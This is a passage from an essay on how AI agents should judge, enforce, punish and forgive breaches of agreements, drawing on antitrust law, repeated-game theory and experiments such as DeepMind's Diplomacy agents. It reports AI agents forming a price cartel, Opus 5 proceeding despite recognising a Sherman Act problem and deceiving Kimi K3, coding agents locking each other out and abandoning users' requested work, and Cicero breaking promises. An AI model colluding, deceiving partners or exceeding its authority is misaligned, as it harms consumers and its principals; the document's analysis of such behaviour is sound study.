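The law is harder to apply to what Calvano and Fish and their colleagues observed, because the sellers in those experiments never agreed to anything. A firm may generally watch a competitor's price and match it. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that competing Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. Some states have since gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 makes it illegal either to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade or to coerce another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. New York has banned landlords from coordinating rents through algorithms.

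An agent that matches a competitor's price is probably acting lawfully, but if it also writes "please restore your price and I'll hold mine", it creates evidence of an agreement. The US Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to fix prices as unlawful even when the competitor never answers. A complaint about a breach can be such an invitation, so an agent should check what the complaint would defend before sending it.

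### Four questions to ask about an agreement

An agreement deserves to be enforced only if it is lawful, the principal authorised the agent to make it, it harms no one outside it, and the principal would endorse it after seeing the full terms and the messages that led to it. The agent needs to check all four conditions because an agreement can meet any three and still fail the fourth.

| Agreement | Lawful | Authorised | Harmless to outsiders | Principals would endorse it |
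|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms A and B share traffic speeds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three vending agents set a minimum price | No | Doubtful | No | Perhaps |
| Three coding agents keep one version of a program and drop two | Yes | No | Yes | Two probably would not |
| A and B send their vans past a school to save two minutes | Probably | Perhaps | No | Perhaps not |

The second row shows why the principal's approval is not enough. A vending machine's owner might welcome a cartel because it makes the owner money. The third row describes the truce in Anthropic's turf-war experiment, where the agents broke no law and harmed no outsiders but gave away work that their users had asked for.

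Small changes can also turn a good agreement into a bad one. A and B learn little about each other's commercial plans from traffic speeds. If their agents began adding next month's delivery charges to the daily file, the exchange would help the firms avoid competing on price, and it could be unlawful even if neither agent proposed a price. A's agent should then stop exchanging charges, but could keep exchanging speeds if the two can be separated.

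The question about harm to outsiders needs the most judgement of the four. Almost any successful agreement hurts somebody, even if only a competitor that loses customers to a better service, so an agent that counted every such loss as harm would refuse nearly every deal. An agent can instead ask whether the gain comes from doing something better or more cheaply, or from taking something away from people who had no say. A and B's agreement passes this test because they save fuel by sharing traffic data. The vending agents' agreement fails it because they only charge more for the same drinks.

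An agent could also abuse the test to get out of a burdensome promise by deciding that the promise was never authorised. Wei and colleagues' work on who may release a promise suggests that models are already too willing to drop commitments on weak grounds. One safeguard is for the agent to apply the test when it makes the agreement and record the answers. If it later reaches a different answer, it should be able to name the fact that changed, and a person should confirm any doubtful case. But if the agreement is unlawful, the agent must still stop carrying it out, even if it discovers this late or at a convenient time.

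Designers shouldn't leave all of this to the model's own reasoning. Opus 5 correctly identified the Sherman Act problem but later went ahead anyway. TechRepublic recommends putting explicit limits in an agent's instructions, such as a ban on coordinating prices with competitors, and requiring human review of actions, like price changes, that exceed a set level of risk. The Arena models had instructions to maximise their balance but no such limits, so their conduct is weak evidence of how agents with limits would behave.

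### What to do when an agreement fails the test

The agent should first stop carrying out its side of the agreement. In a price cartel, this means going back to setting its price from its own costs and estimate of demand. It should not make further proposals to the other members, including proposals to repair the agreement or replace it with a milder one. Going silent is usually not enough to leave a cartel. Under both American and European law, a firm is in a much better position to show it withdrew if it clearly told the other members or went to the authorities. The principal's lawyers should decide what to send, and the agent should keep every message it has exchanged.

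The agent also should not punish the member that broke the agreement. Punishment can be hard to distinguish from ordinary competition, because a seller whose competitor drops to $2.14 may have a good reason to drop its price too, but the two differ in purpose. A competitive seller picks the price that earns it the most given what others charge, and keeps it for as long as that remains true. A punishing seller accepts a loss it expects to recover once the competitor returns to the agreed price. If an agent plans to raise its price again as soon as the competitor does, it is probably enforcing the cartel.

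Punishing Opus 5 for undercutting would teach it the wrong lesson, since the surest way to avoid punishment next time is to keep prices high. But Opus 5 also deceived Kimi K3 about the pact, and if Kimi K3 does nothing, Opus 5 learns that it can lie without consequence. That matters because an agent that lies in a cartel may well lie elsewhere. Kimi K3 can respond to the lie without restoring the truce by taking it into account when it next considers a lawful deal with Opus 5, for instance by asking for payment in advance.

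Finally, the agent should tell its principal what was agreed, who broke it and what it has stopped doing. In a cartel case it should do this quickly, because competition authorities in the United States and the European Union run leniency programmes under which the first firm to report a cartel can escape penalties entirely, while later firms get less leniency or none. If the agent spends a month trying to fix the problem alone, a competitor may report first and its principal may lose that chance.

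### When keeping a lawful promise has become wasteful

An agreement can pass all four questions and still become wasteful to keep. Suppose B replaces the sensors in its vans, and converting its data into the format A needs now costs B 10 a day. The file is worth only 4 a day to A. If B stops sending it and pays A 4 a day, A is no worse off and B saves 6 a day. Economists and lawyers call this an efficient breach because the breaker can compensate the other side in full and still be better off.

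The case for letting a party break a contract and pay damages has a long history in Anglo-American law. Oliver Wendell Holmes (1897) wrote in *The Path of the Law* that a contractual duty amounts to a prediction that one must pay damages for not performing. Courts in that tradition usually order the party that breaks a contract to pay for the other side's loss, and order it to perform only in exceptional cases. In *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, Markovits and Schwartz (2011) argue that a seller that pays instead of delivering has kept its contract, and that commercial parties often prefer this arrangement because a seller with that choice will charge less.

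Critics reply that B could have asked to be released. Friedmann (1989), in *The Efficient Breach Fallacy*, objects that the theory lets one side take what belongs to the other as long as it pays afterwards. Shiffrin (2007), in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise*, argues that a legal system which makes breach so easy is hard to reconcile with the moral duty to keep promises. A practical objection is that B has to guess A's loss. If A has a hospital contract that depends on the data, the file may be worth 12 a day to A, and B's breach would then save B 10 and cost A 12. Had B asked to be released, A would have demanded at least 12 and B would have offered at most 10, so B would have kept sending the data.

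However, asking has drawbacks too. Once A knows that B saves 10 a day by stopping, it may hold out for 9, and the two agents could spend more time haggling than the data justifies. If B's system fails an hour before the file is due, there may be no time to negotiate. The argument for breaking first and paying later is strongest in such cases, where the loss is small and easy to measure and the payment is certain.

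Payment is rarely certain between AI agents. An agent may lack authority to offer compensation, and it may be dealing with a firm in another country that would never sue over 4 a day. Without payment, a breach may still save more than it costs, but A bears the whole cost. B's agent should therefore ask A for a release before it stops performing, unless the contract already lets it pay instead.

If B gives notice and offers to cover the loss, A's agent has no betrayal to respond to. It should work out what the data is worth to its firm, have someone with authority approve the terms, and release B from the agreement. If A withheld its own data to force B to keep converting files, the work would cost B 10 a day and be worth 4 to A. But if B stops without notice and keeps the savings, A's agent can treat it as an ordinary breach, even if B later shows that stopping was efficient.

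## How severe retaliation should be and how long it should last

If B broke a worthwhile agreement on purpose, A's agent can retaliate by withholding its own data. B has to lose more from the punishment than it gained from the breach, or it will still benefit from breaking its word. But punishing B usually harms A as well, so A's agent should look for the smallest punishment that works.

While B is still withholding data, A loses nothing by withholding its own, so its agent should do so to protect the firm. Once B is ready to exchange data again, both firms lose if A keeps withholding, because each gets 1 a morning instead of 3.

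### How many mornings are enough

When B breaks the agreement, it gets 5 that morning instead of 3, a gain of 2. If both firms then withhold for k mornings, B gets 1 instead of 3 on each of them, a loss of 2 each time. The losses come later, so B discounts them. It has no reason to breach if

2(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ 2,

which means that the sum in brackets must be at least 1. With δ at 0.9, one morning gives 0.9, which just falls short, and two give 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Two mornings are therefore enough.

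If the punishment never ends, the sum is δ/(1 − δ), which equals 1 at the grim-trigger threshold of δ = 0.5. No amount of mutual withholding will deter a firm whose discount factor is below 0.5.

Tit-for-tat has to deter two kinds of breach. In the first, B starts withholding and never stops, and the threshold for δ is again 0.5. In the second, B withholds on Tuesday and sends on Wednesday, while A is withholding in reply. B then gets 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3, so it gains 2 on Tuesday and loses 3 on Wednesday. That deters B only if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), or 2/3. Tit-for-tat therefore needs a δ of at least 2/3 to deter both.

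These figures are based on A noticing every breach. If B sends last week's speeds instead of this morning's, and A's agent catches this only half the time, the punishment B expects is half as large, so the sum must reach 2. At a δ of 0.9, that takes three mornings. The table shows how many mornings of mutual withholding are needed to deter B at different levels of patience and detection.

| Discount factor | A notices every breach | A notices half | A notices a quarter |
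|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 6 | No length is enough |
| 0.6 | 3 | No length is enough | No length is enough |

When B is impatient, better detection deters it more than longer punishment does, because B gives little weight to distant mornings. A designer whose agent misses many breaches would do better to improve its checks than to lengthen its penalties.

Retaliation also can't deter B when it stands to gain a lot from a single breach. If withholding data one morning helped B win a contract and gain 20, the sum would have to reach 10 to deter it. At a δ of 0.9, the sum can't exceed 9, even if A withholds forever. A needs some other protection in such cases, like money in escrow.

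Longer punishments also do more damage when the agent makes a mistake. Suppose that both firms are honest, but errors set off a punishment after one normal morning in ten. If each punishment lasts two mornings, the firms lose about 17% of all mornings to punishment. If it lasts three, they lose 23%, and if it lasts ten, they lose half. Under grim trigger, the exchange ends for good after about ten mornings on average. An agent that can't rule out errors should therefore keep its punishments close to the minimum needed to deter violations.

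### Why the victim may want to call off the punishment

Suppose A's agent announces that it will withhold data for two mornings, and B's agent offers to start sending its own data again at once if they disregard what happened on Tuesday. If A accepts, both firms get 3 instead of 1. The threat is credible by the usual test, because neither agent could gain by abandoning the punishment alone. But both gain if they abandon it together, so the threat won't deter B if B expects A to accept such an offer.

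For this reason, Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted that players who can talk to each other would carry out punishments that hurt both sides. They called an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the courses of play it prescribes is worse for both players than another it prescribes. Two mornings of mutual withholding fail this requirement because both firms would rather follow the course prescribed for when both have kept their word.

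In their solution for the prisoner's dilemma, the cheater cooperates while the victim defects. In the traffic example, B sends its data for one morning while A sends nothing, and then the normal exchange resumes. A gets 5 that morning, so it has no reason to call off the punishment. B gets 0. With δ at 0.9, B counts this as a loss of 2.7 when deciding whether to breach, which is more than the 2 it would gain.

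B's agent also has to be willing to send data for nothing. If it refuses, it gets 1 that morning, but the punishment starts again the next day. Counting all later mornings, B gets 27 by accepting at once and 25.3 by refusing for a day first, so it should accept. Under Farrell and Maskin's rules, if A, the victim, departs from the prescribed punishment, B's punishment ends and A's begins, so A can't demand a second free morning.

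In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin credit Eric van Damme with showing that players need no more patience to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with this requirement than without it. The requirement does matter in other games. For instance, two firms competing on price can share the full profits of a cartel only if each gets at least nearly a third. In *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017), Günther found and repaired a mistake in one step of the original proof and confirmed its conditions. Miller and Watson modelled the negotiation itself and found that how well the players can do depends heavily on their relative bargaining power.

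If two agents both follow strict tit-for-tat, a single breach leads them to punish each other in turn indefinitely. If B withholds on Tuesday, A withholds on Wednesday while B sends, then B withholds on Thursday while A sends, and so on. At a δ of 0.9, this pattern is worth about 26.3 to A from Wednesday onwards, compared with 30 if A had overlooked the breach. Retaliating would be better for A only if B could recognise the punishment as deserved and not retaliate in response.

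Letting the victim profit gives A's agent a reason to exaggerate or invent breaches, because A gets 5 instead of 3 on any morning when it persuades B that B owes it free data. B should accept such an arrangement only if it can check the evidence itself.

### One punishment for every breach

A designer doesn't need a separate penalty for each way of breaking the agreement, or extra penalties for agents that resist. Abreu (1988) proved in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* that any course of play that an equilibrium can sustain can also be sustained by instructions that specify only the normal course of play and one punishment for each player. The players start a player's punishment after any breach by that player, and restart it if the player departs from the punishment too.

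A and B would need only three instructions. Normally, both send. If B breaches, B sends for one morning while A withholds, and then both send again. If A breaches, they do the same with the roles reversed. Abreu writes that there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime."

In Abreu's setting, everyone sees every move and nobody makes mistakes, so a sufficient threat prevents every breach and nobody has to carry it out. Even a severe threat then does no harm. Where errors can set off punishments, a more severe punishment does more harm each time it is triggered, so Abreu's result doesn't justify treating a late file like a stolen customer list.

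The result also depends on players moving at the same time. *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2004) shows that it can fail when a round has several steps. In one example, the first player can either cooperate or divide a bribe of 10 between two others, who then accept or refuse. Each refuses only if it expects to get at least as much in the next round as the bribe it turns down. If the next round were the same whatever the bribe, both would have to expect 10, because the first player could offer the full amount to either of them. But there is only 10 to share, so the threat to refuse works only if the next round depends on which bribe they refused. Commercial deals often have several steps, such as an order, a delivery and a payment, so an agent may need different responses to different breaches.

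### DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments

In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an experiment on retaliation among software agents that played the board game Diplomacy. In the game, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate before each turn and then move at the same time, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, started with agents that already played well without communicating. These agents, which were not language models, had learned by imitating human games and then by trial and error. The researchers gave them two formal systems for making agreements with one other player about the next turn. The first let two players agree only to leave each other's territory alone, while the second had them agree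 on the exact moves each would make. Under the first system, agents that made agreements and always kept them won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents, and under the second, up to 2.49 times as often.

The researchers then added agents that broke their agreements. A simple deviator made an agreement and then chose its move as if it had made none. A conditional deviator assumed its partner would keep the agreement, looked for its own best move, and broke the agreement whenever it expected to gain even slightly. The conditional deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

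Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. The first kind of agent refused all further agreements with a player that had broken one. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, but they could still keep some of it when few of the other players defended themselves this way. The second kind, the sanctioning agent, spent the rest of the game choosing the moves that maximised its own chance of winning minus the offender's. It would therefore give up one percentage point of its own chance to lower the offender's by two. It still kept its own agreements. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents did.

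These deviators took every small opportunity to break an agreement, so they were punished early in the game. The researchers therefore built one that kept all its agreements until the gain from a breach rose above one threshold and the danger of retaliation fell below another. They tested it against six sanctioning agents, playing more than 40,000 games at each setting of the two thresholds, and kept the best setting. The table gives the results.

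| | Agreements to leave each other alone | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Overall advantage over sanctioning agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Over all its games, the deviator won only slightly more often than the agents it played against. It won 53% of the time when it betrayed a partner, compared with the roughly 14% expected for each of seven equal players. That gap likely overstates the benefit of betrayal, because the deviator picked moments when its partners could do little about it, and it was probably often close to winning already.

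Its late breaches fit the theory of repeated games, since others have few turns left to punish a player near the end. A's agent should expect the same risk in the last weeks of a contract, and can reduce it by exchanging smaller amounts towards the end or asking for payment in advance.

Sanctioning also hurts the agents that do it. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* reports that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to an equilibrium, because an agent could gain a little by breaking agreements itself or by leaving the sanctioning to others. It suggests that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might be needed to stop cooperation from eroding. The agents also had an easier task than A's agent does. Each could see every move and compare it with a precise agreement, so it never punished an honest partner by mistake.

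Meta's Cicero, also published in 2022, played Diplomacy by negotiating with people in English and finished in the top tenth of players in an online league. *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) describes games in which Cicero broke its promises, although Meta had tried to make it honest. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the scoring so that players gained by disbanding their armies. Agents built on language models reached high total scores together, but other players could exploit them.

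### Experiments on punishment among people

A's agent can punish B by withholding something B wants or by spending its own resources to make B worse off, which economists call costly punishment. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) compared the two in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 104 students in Boston. After each round there was a 75% chance of another. A player could cooperate by paying 1 to give the other player 2 in one version and 3 in another, or defect by taking 1 from the other player. Some groups could also pay 1 to make the other player lose 4.

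With this third choice, the share of cooperative moves rose from 21% to 52% in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second. Average earnings did not change significantly, because the losses from punishment offset the gains from cooperation. The highest earners tended to answer defection with defection, while the lowest earners tended to answer it with costly punishment, which rarely restored cooperation and sometimes set off a series of reprisals. In the first version, none of the five highest earners used costly punishment.

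*When Punishment Pays* (2013) objects that this finding holds only for pairs. Two people can already protect themselves with tit-for-tat, so costly punishment adds little. In a larger group, a member who retaliates by no longer contributing also hurts those who contributed, whereas a targeted penalty hurts only the offender. The objection is a good one, but the finding still applies to A and B because they are a pair. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) also studied pairs, with one player stronger than the other. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated. Adding punishment didn't help further, and under some conditions it made the punished player more likely to defect and retaliate.

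Punishment works less well in groups when the offender can retaliate. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let group members pay to punish each other for contributing too little to a common fund, then let the punished members punish in return. They did so about a quarter of the time. Cooperative members became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups with no punishment. In later experiments of this kind, groups that could talk contributed and earned more than groups that could not, whether or not members could retaliate.

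People also punish those who have done nothing wrong. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on the same experiment run in 16 cities, with 1,120 students in total. In groups of four, each student received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member. The groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which a member could pay one token to take three away from another.

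In Boston, average contributions were 9.3 tokens without punishment and 18.0 with it. In Athens, they were 6.4 without it and 5.7 with it. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five. In some cities, students punished members who had contributed at least as much as they had about as harshly as those who had contributed less. The more a city's students punished people who had matched or exceeded their own contributions, the less they contributed on average. Much of this punishment was probably revenge, since students who had just been punished spent more on punishing cooperators in the next round. They weren't told who had punished them, so they may have guessed that it was the high contributors.

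The students in each city do not represent a whole country. An AI agent can make the same mistake even if it does not share the students' anger. If A withholds its data as a punishment but does not explain why, B's agent may record a breach by A and punish it in return. If both agents follow a rule of answering harm with slightly greater harm, the dispute would then escalate even if both designers had good intentions.

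Fear of punishment may also depend less on strict credibility than the theory suggests. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment, Bayer (2019) found that people cooperated more when others could punish them, and that it made no difference whether carrying out the punishment was in the punisher's interest. Designers shouldn't rely on this among software agents, because a well-informed agent can calculate whether its partner would gain by following through, and it can test the threat with a small breach.

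### Limits for an agent that acts for others

Because other people bear the consequences when A's agent retaliates, it should withhold its own performance before it considers doing anything worse. Withholding served players best in Dreber and colleagues' experiment, and it is more readily allowed under contract law than other forms of self-help. The UNIDROIT Principles, a widely used set of model rules for international contracts, let a party withhold performance until the other side performs, provided that both were due to perform at the same time or the other side was due to perform first.

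That rule covers A while B is withholding data, but if A punishes B by withholding its own for two more mornings after B resumes, A may be in breach of the contract. The simplest remedy is for the agreement to state from the start that any firm that deliberately fails to send its data will receive none for two mornings after it resumes. The penalty should be moderate, because courts in many countries will reduce or refuse to enforce one that is far out of proportion to the interest it protects.

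The agent should never use some forms of retaliation, whatever B has done. It should not send B false speeds, which would deceive B and could endanger its drivers, or break into B's server to recover the missing file. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, with no exception for cases where the owner has broken a contract with the intruder. A designer can prevent much of this retaliation, including lockouts like those in Anthropic's turf-war experiment, by giving the agent only the access it needs for its ordinary work.

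A punishment should be long enough to deter another breach, but not out of proportion to the original one. When δ is 0.9, withholding for two mornings deters B from a breach that gained it 2. A third morning would lose each firm another 2, which might be justified if A's agent misses half of B's breaches but not if it catches them all. If even the shortest punishment that deters B would lose A more than the exchange is worth, A's agent should consider leaving the relationship instead.

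The principal should decide in advance how severely and for how long the agent may retaliate without asking. A's firm might let A withhold traffic data for up to three mornings, but require a person to approve anything longer or anything that affects another contract. Permission to exchange data doesn't automatically include permission to cancel B's fuel discount because the data was late.

The agent should also check whether retaliation would hurt anyone besides B. If B delivers medicines to a hospital, losing traffic data could delay patients' treatment. A's agent could keep sending warnings of accidents and closed roads while withholding the ordinary speed data. This weakens the punishment a little, but most of the harm still falls on B.

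Finally, A's agent should tell B what it is doing and when it will stop. It might write that B withheld its data on Tuesday, that A will therefore send nothing on Thursday or Friday, and that A will resume on Monday if B's file arrives by six that morning. B's agent can check each part of the message and has less reason to mistake the punishment for a new breach. A's agent must then do what it announced, but if it learns on Thursday that a server fault caused the missing file, it should resume at once and send B the data it held back.

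## When to forgive and what makes an apology credible

Even a careful agent will sometimes punish an honest partner, because it can't always detect a fault or get an answer to its questions. Game theorists use the term "noise" for errors in carrying out or observing a move. Tit-for-tat handles noise badly, and two agents that use it can do each other lasting harm even though neither meant to break the agreement.

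### How one error becomes a feud

Under tit-for-tat, an honest error sets off the same alternating punishments as a deliberate breach. Here B's server fails on Tuesday.

| Morning | A | B | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Sends | Sends | 3 | 3 |
| Tuesday | Sends | Fails to send | 0 | 5 |
| Wednesday | Withholds | Sends | 5 | 0 |
| Thursday | Sends | Withholds | 0 | 5 |
| Friday | Withholds | Sends | 5 | 0 |

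The pattern continues until a second error breaks it. If the firm whose turn it is to send fails to do so, both withhold from then on. If the firm whose turn it is to withhold sends its file by accident, the normal exchange resumes. Over a long run with errors of both sorts, the four combinations of moves come up equally often, and each firm averages

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25

instead of nearly 3. Making errors rarer only delays the damage. If 1% of moves go wrong, the first error arrives after about 50 mornings, but the long-run average is still 2.25.

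Delivery firms would probably do worse than that, because a server often fails to send a file but hardly ever sends one that the agent has decided to withhold. Without such accidental deliveries, nothing restores the exchange, so after the second failure both firms withhold for good and get a payoff of 1 each.

### How much an agent can afford to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after cooperation, but after a defection it retaliates only some of the time. Molander worked out how generous it can be in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985). The formula uses the standard letters for the four payoffs: T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5 here); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (3); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). The highest safe probability of forgiving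 is

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

The first term comes from the case where B cheats once. B gains T − R, or 2, on the first morning and loses R − S, or 3, on the next if A retaliates. A retaliates with probability 1 − q, so B's expected loss is 3(1 − q), which equals 2 when q = 1/3. At that value, a patient B breaks even. If A forgave more often, B would profit from cheating now and then.

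The second term comes from a partner that never sends. It gets 5 when A forgives and 1 otherwise, so it averages 1 + 4q, which reaches the honest payoff of 3 only when q is 1/2. The lower of the two limits on q applies.

A should forgive an impatient partner less often, because retaliation comes a morning after the gain. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the limit on forgiveness falls from 33% to about 26%. At a δ of 2/3 it reaches zero, which leaves ordinary tit-for-tat. If A notices only half of B's breaches, it should forgive none of those it sees.

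Forgiving a third of the time is enough to end most feuds quickly. When two agents both do this, an error leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. If mutual cooperation earns 3 points per round, each agent averages about 2.97 with errors in 1% of moves and about 2.7 with errors in 10%. Nowak and Sigmund reported in *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992) that in their simulations of evolving strategies, strict tit-for-tat drove out the defectors and was then replaced by the generous version, which sometimes forgives.

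A firm may not want an agent that decides at random whether to retaliate. If the data's value is proportional to its amount, A's agent can get the same average effect by withholding two thirds of its file after every breach.

### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

An agent using contrite tit-for-tat also keeps track of who was in the wrong. When B's server fails on Tuesday, B's agent knows it was at fault. It accepts A's retaliation on Wednesday without retaliating in turn, and both firms send on Thursday. A cheat gains nothing from this rule, because A still retaliates every time.

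Contrition repairs errors in carrying out a move, provided the agent that made the error knows about it, but not errors in observing a move. If B sent a file and A's spam filter deleted it, A's agent believes that B broke the agreement, and B's agent sees A withhold for no apparent reason. Neither agent has anything to be contrite about, so they take turns retaliating as they would under tit-for-tat. Generosity ends feuds started by either kind of error, since it doesn't depend on knowing whose fault the first error was.

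Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. If A and B both use it, then after B's failure on Tuesday, A gets 0 and switches to withholding, while B gets 5 and repeats its move. Both withhold on Wednesday, get 1 each, and switch back to sending on Thursday. They also recover from an error in observation, but this takes one morning longer. Nowak and Sigmund found that the strategy did better than tit-for-tat in the longer evolutionary simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993).

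It would work badly for the delivery firms. If B always withheld, A's agent would send every other morning. B would then average 3, as much as it gets from honesty, and A would average 0.5. A single morning of mutual withholding would also not quite deter a breach at a δ of 0.9.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the three approaches in tournaments and simulations. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster. A's agent rarely knows which sort of partner it has, but it can combine the two strategies by being generous about B's failures and contrite about its own. If A's server fails, its agent should say so at once and accept a morning without B's data.

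### What people do when mistakes are common

People playing for money are more patient than tit-for-tat when moves are sometimes changed by accident. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's move. Players knew when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another. The table gives the results for the version in which cooperating took 2 points from the player and gave the partner 8.

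| Share of moves reversed | Cooperated overall | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Went back to cooperating after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

The researchers call the behaviour in the third column leniency and the behaviour in the fourth forgiveness. With noise, the most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing. Few people used tit-for-tat, and the researchers found no sign that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift. Many players said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which succeeded.

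Leniency was profitable when cooperation was valuable enough to sustain. When cooperating took 2 from a player's payoff and added only 3 to the partner's, constant defection was the only equilibrium, the most common strategy, and the one that earned the most.

A lenient rule is also easy to exploit once a partner works it out. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating would beat one who punishes only after two defections in a row. In the traffic example, B would withhold every other morning and average 4. A would never see two failures in a row, so it would keep sending and average 1.5.

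### What an apology has to cost

An apology could help an agent tell a partner that made a mistake from one that is testing how much it will tolerate, but only if apologizing is harder for the second. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, conclude from earlier models that apologies can stop a spiral of retaliation if they require a sacrifice, are impossible to fake, or some combination of the two. A language model's words require no sacrifice and can be faked. Rosenstock told Science News, in *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, that for a present-day chatbot "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry".

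Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, calculated how much a player must give up when it apologises. They modelled a population of 100 simple programmed players in which successful strategies spread by imitation. Pairs could agree to cooperate in every round of a repeated game that lasted ten rounds on average. A player that cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2. Players sometimes did the opposite of what they intended. A player that defected owed the other a penalty of 4 points, and the agreement ended.

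Under these rules, the most successful players kept the agreement while it lasted and, once it broke, took revenge by defecting in every remaining round. This still led to more cooperation than in a population that couldn't make agreements.

The researchers then let a player that had defected pay the other a smaller sum as an apology, after which the agreement continued. The outcome depended on the sum:

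- Below 1, cheats took over the population. They entered agreements, defected in every round and apologised every time, since each apology cost less than the cooperation it replaced.
- Between 1 and 4, the best strategy was to cooperate, pay after a mistake, and forgive a partner that paid. When 10% of moves went wrong, this raised cooperation well above the level that revenge had achieved.
- Far above that range, from about 7 at the same error rate, apologising cost honest players more than it was worth, and revenge won again.

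When players could set their own terms, those that demanded a larger apology than they would pay themselves always did badly.

The same reasoning applies to the delivery firms. B gains 2 by withholding its data, so if it paid less than 2 with each apology, it could profit by repeatedly cheating and apologising. A loses 3, so full compensation exceeds B's gain. But if A notices only half of the breaches, B pays an average of 1.5 per breach, which is less than it gains. The payment would then have to exceed 4 to make cheating unprofitable.

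The compensation can be something other than money. B loses 3 from the free morning of data in Farrell and Maskin's penalty, which is also more than it gained.

An agent that always penalises itself for its own breaches becomes a target if its partners never do the same. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023; journal version *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, 2025) simulated this with 900 players on a 30-by-30 grid. Each player played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against its four neighbours, then sometimes copied a neighbour that had scored better. Some strategies always cooperated or always defected. Others had "guilt", meaning that they lost points after defecting, and some of these then switched to cooperation. Some players with guilt lost points whoever their partner was, while others lost them only if the partner was also the sort that did.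 Checking the partner could also lose a player points.

Players that checked their partner and then switched to cooperation dominated the grid when guilt took away between about 1 and 8 points and checking took away at most 0.1. Cooperating took 1 point from a player and gave its partner 2. When everyone could meet everyone, these players flourished only if checking took away very little and guilt took away about 1 point. Players that felt guilt with any partner died out in that setting because defectors exploited them. Some survived on the grid, and more survived on networks with a few highly connected players, where like-minded neighbours shielded them.

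These players followed fixed rules and made no accidental errors, so the ranges don't apply to commercial agents. But the weakness of one-sided guilt is a good reason to write the same repair terms for both firms into the agreement at the start.

### Apologies between language models

In *From Apology to Action* (2026), Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues tested whether language models act on their apologies. In each of 8,640 games, two copies of the same model learned the outcome of a supposed earlier round of a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a message and picked a reason. Each then read the other's message and chose whether to cooperate in the next round. In 480 of the games, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points.

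The table covers games in which one agent defected against a cooperating partner and then apologised. The "next" columns give the share of games in which each agent cooperated in the following round.

| Model | Free apology: apologiser next | Free apology: partner next | Offered payment when possible | Paid apology: apologiser next | Paid apology: partner next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
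| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

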